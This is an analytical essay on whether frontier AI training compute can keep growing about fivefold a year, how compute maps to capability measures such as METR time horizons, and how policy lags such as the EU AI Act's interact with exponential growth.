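Growth in compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. The product is 5.2x a year, close to the measured growth of compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow only 1.49x a year, doubling every 21 months.

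Even that slower rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for improvement in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with data from only one of those periods would have estimated a very different long-run rate.

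Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, savings or new investors.

In August, however, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the following quarter. This growth makes larger training runs easier to finance, but a training budget that grows 3.5x a year will eventually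 need revenue to keep up.

### Power and construction

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5x a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and their power demand 2.0x. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

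Pilz and colleagues think chip makers and investors can probably meet the first two requirements, but they expect power to be the main constraint because no existing industrial site uses that much. So far, power capacity at the largest sites is growing about as fast as projected. Doubling every year from the 300 megawatts of xAI's Colossus in March 2025 gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, when Epoch AI described the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. Developers could get around the power limit at any one site by spreading a training run over several.

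Growth in training compute could slow even if the supercomputer trend continues to 2030. The projected system performs 2 × 10²² operations per second. At the 40% utilisation that *Slowdown After 2028* assumes, a nine-month run would produce about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require about eight times as much by mid-2030. Training runs have so far grown faster than supercomputers, partly because the runs got longer and partly because company-owned systems grew faster than the rest, at 2.7x a year. Multiplying 2.7 by the 1.4x annual growth in run length gives 3.8x a year, which accounts for most of the growth in training compute.

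Construction gives some advance notice of what developers will be able to train. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and Epoch AI tracks them through permits and satellite images. In its June 2026 list, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and no other site to exceed that until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then become the largest site in January 2028, with 3.7 million. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would reach about 5 million by then.

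These capacities limit the size of training runs. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the whole site could do 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach almost exactly that level in August 2027. The same calculation for Hyperion gives 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October 2028, compared with 9 × 10²⁸ on the fivefold trend. Under known plans for single sites, fivefold annual growth therefore looks feasible into 2027 but not in 2028.

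Developers could still close the shortfall, which is a factor of 2.6. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the operations a chip can do, and developers could spread a run across several sites. The June list also leaves out late additions. In November, Colossus 2 was already a third larger than projected in June. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 44% of the world's AI compute.

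### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, argues that construction will take longer as projects get bigger.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
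| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors do not know what a thousandfold expansion will earn, so they will probably fund it in steps and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. If every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, the accumulated delays would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

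One objection is that developers can build faster when they want to, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus in 122 days. Investors may also learn to judge future returns without waiting for each finished product. The size of the effect is uncertain too, since the article mostly puts the increase at about a year but puts it at eight months in its discussion of uncertainty.

Early evidence does not show the predicted slowdown. The article estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2x a year. OpenAI's president later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This only partly tests the prediction, because a company can complete several years of earlier plans before longer lead times affect its spending. The article also predicted that training runs would keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years, even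 if growth in total compute slowed, because developers could shift chips from other work.

### Why training runs cannot keep outgrowing chip supply

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows 5x a year, its share of the world's computing power doubles each year, which can continue only while that share is small.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 40% utilisation, they could do roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. At that time, a training run on the fivefold trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 0.5% of the world's yearly total. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in less than eight years.

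No developer has all the world's chips, so any one developer will reach the limit sooner. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of operational compute at the end of 2025. If its share stayed at 12%, it would have to devote all its compute to a single training run by mid-2030. If it could spare only a quarter of its compute for that run, it would reach the limit in mid-2028. These dates assume that the world's stock of chips also grows 2.5x a year, and faster growth would make them later.

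Developers can delay the limit by taking a larger share of supply. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

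After that, their compute could grow only as fast as world supply. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar has been improving 1.49x a year. Together, these give 2.5x annual growth in compute, which matches the growth in chip sales. To sustain fourfold annual growth, spending would have to rise about 2.7x a year. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

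AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI compute will grow only 2.25x a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Growth at that rate from the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives the same total.

### How earlier forecasts of a slowdown fared

Arguments that growth in compute will run into limits predate the current boom. OpenAI presented the trend it reported in 2018 as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. But Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, argued that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, its growth was also less sustainable than they thought, and each increase had produced less progress.

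Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated when cost would limit growth in training compute. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the resulting training runs at the rates Google charged for its chips. By October 2022, one run would cost $3.5 billion, as much as the US National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory. By October 2024, it would cost more than the Apollo programme's yearly budget, adjusted for the size of the economy. In June 2026, it would pass US GDP. Doubling performance per dollar every two years would delay this only until May 2027.

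Chip supply set an even earlier limit. By the end of 2025, a single training run that kept up with the trend would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. They also warned that traffic between thousands of processors was becoming hard to manage. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most and might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

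Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. By July 2025, it overestimated the compute used for Grok 4 by a factor of about a thousand. But compute kept growing quickly after the break. Epoch AI measured growth of 4x to 5x a year up to May 2024, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had expected growth to "slow rather than end abruptly", but they didn't say to what rate. They gave the example of a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4. It would have needed at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about twice Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4.

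The assumed growth rate mattered far more than the exact limit. The time until an exponential trend reaches a limit is

years = ln(limit / current level) / ln g

At OpenAI's rate, underestimating the supply of chips by a factor of ten would have moved the date by only about a year. Changing the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait. If compute grew fivefold a year at constant prices, starting from Lohn and Musser's low estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3, the cost of training would not reach their figure for US GDP until mid-2030, or late 2031 if performance per dollar also doubled every four years.

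Their policy advice depended on how far growth would slow. They recommended that governments concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute, and that they widen access to large models. There are other good reasons to do both. But leading developers went on to increase training budgets by about 3.5x a year, so compute stayed important for longer than the report predicted. Lyzhov's 2021 argument that growth had stalled had the same weakness, since a break in one trend does not show how fast compute will grow afterwards.

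### Forecasts from 2027 to 2030

Current forecasts differ mainly in which limit slows growth first and how fast compute grows afterward. The table starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and assumes fivefold growth until each slowdown.

| What happens | Growth afterwards | Doubling time afterwards | Largest run in July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5x | 5.2 months | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Runs stop getting longer in May 2027 | 3.6x | 6.5 months | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
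| Growth falls to that of chip supply in January 2028 | 2.5x | 9 months | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Spending stops rising in January 2028 | 1.49x | 21 months | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The most pessimistic of these paths is close to Vladimir Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*. He estimates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing about 3.55x a year. If that continued, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks the 2028 system is only just plausible, and that nobody will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, he expects growth of 1.4x a year from cheaper hardware alone. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

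One commenter on the post expects a milder slowdown because chip factories could keep expanding after AI budgets level off, and competition could cut chip designers' profit margins. The commenter's median estimate is growth of 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Nesov replies that eliminating those margins would lower costs only once, saving less than three years. Both still expect growth far below today's rate. The revenue figures for 2026 cast more doubt on Nesov's timing, because they make it more likely that spending will keep rising beyond 2028.

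OpenAI's plans also point to slower growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted the company's reported spending projections into FLOP. By their estimate, its research compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly. The conversion involves guesses about chips, prices and utilisation, and they call the scenario primarily illustrative. Spending plans can also change quickly. Still, a buyer's own projection of slower growth is useful evidence, particularly when the buyer has reasons to sound optimistic to investors.

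By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and notes that substantial automation of AI research could also change the trend. Epoch AI's dashboard likewise describes current trends as set to continue through 2030.

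These projections conflict less with the forecasts of a slowdown than they seem to. Compute that grows 2.5x a year is still growing exponentially, and the supercomputer trend can continue to 2030 even if the largest training runs fall behind their old trend. Growth of 5x a year until 2030 is harder to defend, because developers would have to replace the growth that came from longer training runs and keep increasing their share of the world's chips. The 2026 revenue figures also make it look unlikely that spending will stop growing by 2028. Growth of roughly 2.5x to 3.6x a year after 2027 or 2028 fits the physical evidence better than either extreme, though a collapse in investment or a large economic boost from AI could push growth outside that range.

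## From compute growth to capability growth

Lawmakers care about training compute mainly because more compute tends to produce more capable models. But exponential growth in compute need not produce exponential growth in capability. On one widely used scale, the best models improve by the same amount each year while their training compute grows fivefold. On another, many of the same models improve by a constant factor each year. Much of the disagreement over whether AI progress is linear or exponential comes from the choice of scale.

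### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers can often predict a model's test results from its training compute with a power law, in which multiplying compute by ten always multiplies some measure of error by the same fraction. Lohn used an example from OpenAI, which had tested how often models of different sizes wrote a computer program that solved the problem set:

−ln(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

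Here C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants. The left side falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. Lohn expressed compute in dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. His curve gives a pass rate of 74% at that price and about 91% for a model costing $1 trillion. These two pass rates imply that k is about 0.13, so each tenfold increase in spending cuts the left side by a quarter. The other values in the table follow from that.

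| Training cost | Pass rate | Logarithm of the odds of success | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 74.0% | 1.05 | 5% |
| $1 billion | 79.8% | 1.38 | 11% |
| $10 billion | 84.5% | 1.70 | 19% |
| $100 billion | 88.2% | 2.01 | 28% |
| $1 trillion | 91.0% | 2.31 | 39% |

The three columns describe the same models but show different returns to compute. The pass rate shows diminishing returns, since the first tenfold increase in compute adds 5.8 points and the last adds only 2.8. The logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rises by about 0.3 with each tenfold increase, so if compute grows exponentially, an index based on that logarithm rises in a nearly straight line. The last column, which assumes that the ten attempts are independent, shows increasing returns over this range.

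Lohn gives a similar example. A model that multiplies two numbers has to get every digit right, so its ability to multiply can seem to appear suddenly even if its accuracy on each digit improves slowly.

The intermediate values are approximate. Lohn's figure for a $10 million model is 64%, while the curve through his other two figures gives 67%. The calculation also assumes that methods don't change. By the time he wrote in December 2023, adapted versions of GPT-4 had already scored 94.4% on this test, higher than his curve predicted for a trillion-dollar model.

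Ho and colleagues' 2025 formula also allows for better algorithms and data, which add about 0.30 to a model's score each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds another 0.27 (0.168 × ln 5), so the score rises linearly by about 0.57 a year. If compute grew 2.5x a year instead, the score would still rise by 0.45 a year. After three years, compute would be an eighth of what fivefold growth would have produced, but the score would have risen just a fifth less. A capability index is therefore a poor way to detect a slowdown in compute growth. Such a slowdown may also reduce capability growth less than people expect, unless progress in algorithms slows with it.

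### The same models on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of the models tested on them, using one scale for both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which charts the index, points out that only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so a score 10% higher doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks.

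Epoch AI describes the top score as rising linearly since September 2024, and the scores support this. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The top score rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For tasks without usable human times, it relies on estimates. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

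chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR fits an exponential trend to these horizons over time.

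| Model | Release | Capabilities index | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2 hours | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours | 7.7 |

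The first five horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January with results on a larger set of tasks. The last dates from March, after METR corrected an error in its method.

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points and the time horizon grew about 200-fold, or 3.75 index points for each doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 98 days, within the range METR reports for recent years. The linear index and the exponential horizon therefore reflect much the same progress. The match is only approximate, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical index scores but their horizons differ by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that index growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while horizon growth accelerated by 40% that October.

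A modest improvement in test results can double a model's time horizon because METR's tasks vary so widely in length. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, a span of about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that span, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that solved another 6% would then double its time horizon while gaining only six points on an ordinary test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, reports that accuracy on HCAST, METR's main collection of tasks, is enough by itself to predict the exponential trend.

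Chess has the same ambiguity, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computers have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, and neither description is more correct.

### Which scale matters for policy

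The right scale depends on the harm or benefit a policy addresses. An extra point on the capabilities index has no fixed real-world effect. The index is useful for comparing models and noticing changes in the pace of progress, but a law that applied above a score of 160 would need a reason from outside the index for choosing 160.

Time horizons are easier to interpret because they are measured in human working time, but an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, as METR explains on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, like a new employee or a freelancer. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects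 horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A model's time horizon also depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only a little over an hour at 80%. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised should look at the 80% figure, or a stricter one. An attacker who can try many times and needs only one success may accept 50% or less. But retries help less than you would expect from the average success rate. On tasks of about one and a half to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

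For misuse, I would give most weight to tests of the whole harmful task. If an attack requires ten steps to go right, the last column of the power-law table is a better guide than the pass rate. With each tenfold increase in compute, a regulator watching only the pass rate would see smaller gains, while the chance of a successful attack rose by larger amounts.

### Doubling times from 196 days to 89

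METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow depends on the time period and the set of tasks used. Its January 2026 release compares the original set of 170 tasks with the new set of 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks | A 12-hour horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | 43 hours |
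| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | 209 hours |

The since-2019 figure for the new tasks combines old and new results because METR did not retest the earliest models. The forecasts in the last column range from about one 40-hour working week to more than five.

Some of the difference between windows probably reflects real acceleration. The 95% interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure, and Epoch AI's separate analysis also finds faster growth from 2024. The 89-day figure deserves less confidence because short windows give noisy growth rates and METR gives no interval for it. It also predates the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so the corrected growth rate should be slightly slower.

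Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two sets share most of their tasks.

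*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January release, puts growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. It notes that METR's original report suggested three to five months, but from only six data points. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so cheaply.

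Training compute doubles every 5.2 months. Over the whole period since 2019, time horizons have grown more slowly than compute, but since 2023 they have grown faster. A forecaster who assumed a fixed relationship between the two would have missed this change.

### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and few of those remain. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest.

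Small modelling choices therefore make a large difference for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this for Claude Opus 4.6. In one check, METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This can only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula treats failure on a very easy task as extremely unlikely, so even a few such failures flatten the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

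Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Correcting errors in the estimated task lengths could lower them by about another 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

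Errors of this size do not matter much for a rough forecast. A fall from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes is about three quarters of a doubling, which sets the trend back two to three months at recent rates. But such errors are a serious problem for judging the shape of growth, because they most affect the newest and longest horizons, which best distinguish levelling off from accelerating growth.

### Has growth begun to level off?

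Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data do not establish exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the 50% horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

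That comparison favours the sigmoid heavily. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR's curve minimises error in their logarithms. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the models used to fit them. Early models barely affect a score based on raw minutes. For example, a curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5.4 minutes would add only about 2 to the average squared error.

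Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that their results come from fitting past data. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous one.

Later models make the simple sigmoid look wrong. Its ceiling is not stated, but a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here falls in June 2025. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes that April and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes that July. The curve should therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes in June and level off at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

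Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone does not refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new tasks. Those tasks tend to give recent models longer horizons, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55%, the increase in GPT-5's horizon, would bring it to only about five hours. Both the 12-hour estimate and the lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes exceed that.

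This counts against a plateau at three to five hours, but not against a higher one, since early logistic growth looks exponential. Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, in which an AI system's overall capability depends on the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that multiplying several sigmoids that begin one after another can give roughly exponential growth until the last one levels off. On this view, exponential progress continues only if there are new breakthroughs.

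The second model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Horizons had already reached 12 hours that February, and if they keep growing, the two forecasts will diverge at lengths that METR's current tasks cannot measure reliably.

METR rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. The second reason is stronger. It undermines any particular estimate of the ceiling, including Ge and colleagues', but it cannot show that there is no ceiling. Linear growth in the horizon itself is much less plausible. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits far better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

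### Could growth be faster than exponential?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best result across the capabilities index, the time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The comparison provides little evidence for or against a plateau, because all the smooth curves it included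 had to be straight or bend upwards.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. But the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

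Curves that fit past data equally well can give very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's individual task results, compares four curves, including one that levels off. If growth is exponential, the 95% interval for when AI can do tasks that would take a person 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033. If the growth rate rises steadily, the interval is July 2028 to March 2032.

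There is also a theoretical argument that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can do would be able to complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI could exist. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

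Forecasts depend heavily on that missing information. The AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. A value of 1 means no change, and a lower value means doublings get easier. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing this setting from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. To see why the effect is so large, suppose each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes only 12.5 times as long as the first, or about four years if the first takes four months.

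Current evidence does not justify relying on such a curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* favours a different measure, based on human success rates, and says that METR's own measure does not yet support the claim very well. An infinite horizon might also mean less than it seems. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. A model with an infinite METR horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

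## Growth rate, policy delay and the latest date to start

A government that knows roughly how fast compute is growing and how long it takes to make a rule can work out when it has to start. If its legislature is slow, it has to start while the largest models are still hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the ones the rule is meant for.

### The timing rule

Suppose a rule has to be in force when the largest training run reaches some level C, and the policy lag is L years, counted from the decision to act to the day the rule has effect. If compute multiplies by g each year, it multiplies by g^L during the lag. Work must therefore start when compute stands at

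C / g^L

To turn this into a date, let C₀ be today's compute. Compute reaches C after ln(C / C₀) / ln g years, so the time left before work has to start is

ln(C / C₀) / ln g − L

A negative answer means that the date has passed.

For example, a government might want a rule in force by the time a training run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, and need three years to prepare the rule. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 125-fold in three years, so work has to start by the time a run reaches 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year from there, it passes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2025 and reaches 10²⁹ in October 2028.

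A planner who expects linear growth looks at last year's increase and assumes the same amount every year. With fivefold growth, last year's increase is 80% of the current level, so this planner expects compute to reach 1 + 0.8 × L times its current level by the end of the lag, and starts at

C / (1 + 0.8 × L)

With a three-year lag, the linear planner starts when the largest run reaches C / 3.4, or 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where C is the run size the rule was meant for. On the same trend, that happens in January 2028. The rule then takes effect in January 2031, when the largest run is 37 times C.

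| Policy lag | When work has to start | When the linear planner starts | Compute when the linear planner's rule takes effect | How late the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | C / 5 | C / 1.8 | 2.8 × C | 8 months |
| 2 years | C / 25 | C / 2.6 | 9.6 × C | 17 months |
| 3 years | C / 125 | C / 3.4 | 37 × C | 27 months |
| 5 years | C / 3,125 | C / 5 | 625 × C | 4 years |

This calculation is fairly generous to the linear planner because it assumes they update the yearly increase as new models come out. A planner who never updated it would start even later. Even with updates, a regulator that can act within a year would start only eight months late by planning linearly, while a legislature that needs five years would start four years late.

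C depends on a judgement about which models need the rule and cannot be derived from growth data. If the concern is what models can do rather than how large they are, C should be a level of effective compute. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, so work on a rule with a three-year lag would have to start when effective compute reaches C / 3,375.

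### The EU AI Act's five years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began 5.28 years later, on 2 August 2026.

| Step | Date | Growth in compute since the proposal, at 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | | |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 39x | 70x |
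| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 94x | 196x |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 380x | 980x |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,500x | 4,900x |

The compute used in known training runs grew by close to the lower figure. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, the largest run of 2020.

The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Starting from the Commission's white paper on AI, of February 2020, adds 14 months and raises the last figure in the table from 4,900x to about 32,000x. But the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators settled those in the December 2023 agreement, and compute would have grown 39-fold to 71-fold between then and enforcement. Developers had to comply a year before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the lag is a year shorter for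 any company that obeys the law without the threat of a fine. A legislature can therefore take five years over a law and still keep the lag to two or three years for the details that go out of date fastest, provided it settles them late.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under the timing rule, the Commission would have had to publish its proposal in December 2017 for enforcement powers to be in place at GPT-4's release. That was before OpenAI had released its first GPT model or its analysis of compute trends, and nobody could reasonably have drafted those rules then. With a five-year lag and growth this fast, the rule can require a start before anyone knows what the law should contain. In that case, the only practical remedy is to shorten the lag.

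Slower growth would help too. At 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, compute would rise about 130-fold over 5.28 years.

### How errors in the doubling time carry over

Published doubling times differ widely, and the differences affect some forecasts far more than others. The time compute takes to grow by a factor F is

d × log₂ F

where d is the doubling time. The forecast date moves in proportion to d, so a doubling time that is 10% too long makes the wait 10% too long. But the level that compute reaches after a fixed time T is 2^(T/d), with d in the exponent. If one forecaster uses d₁ and another uses d₂, their forecasts differ by a factor of

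2^(T × (1/d₁ − 1/d₂))

which itself grows exponentially with T.

| Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold rise | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 23 months | 205,000x |
| 5.2 months | 35 months | 3,000x |
| 9 months | 60 months | 102x |

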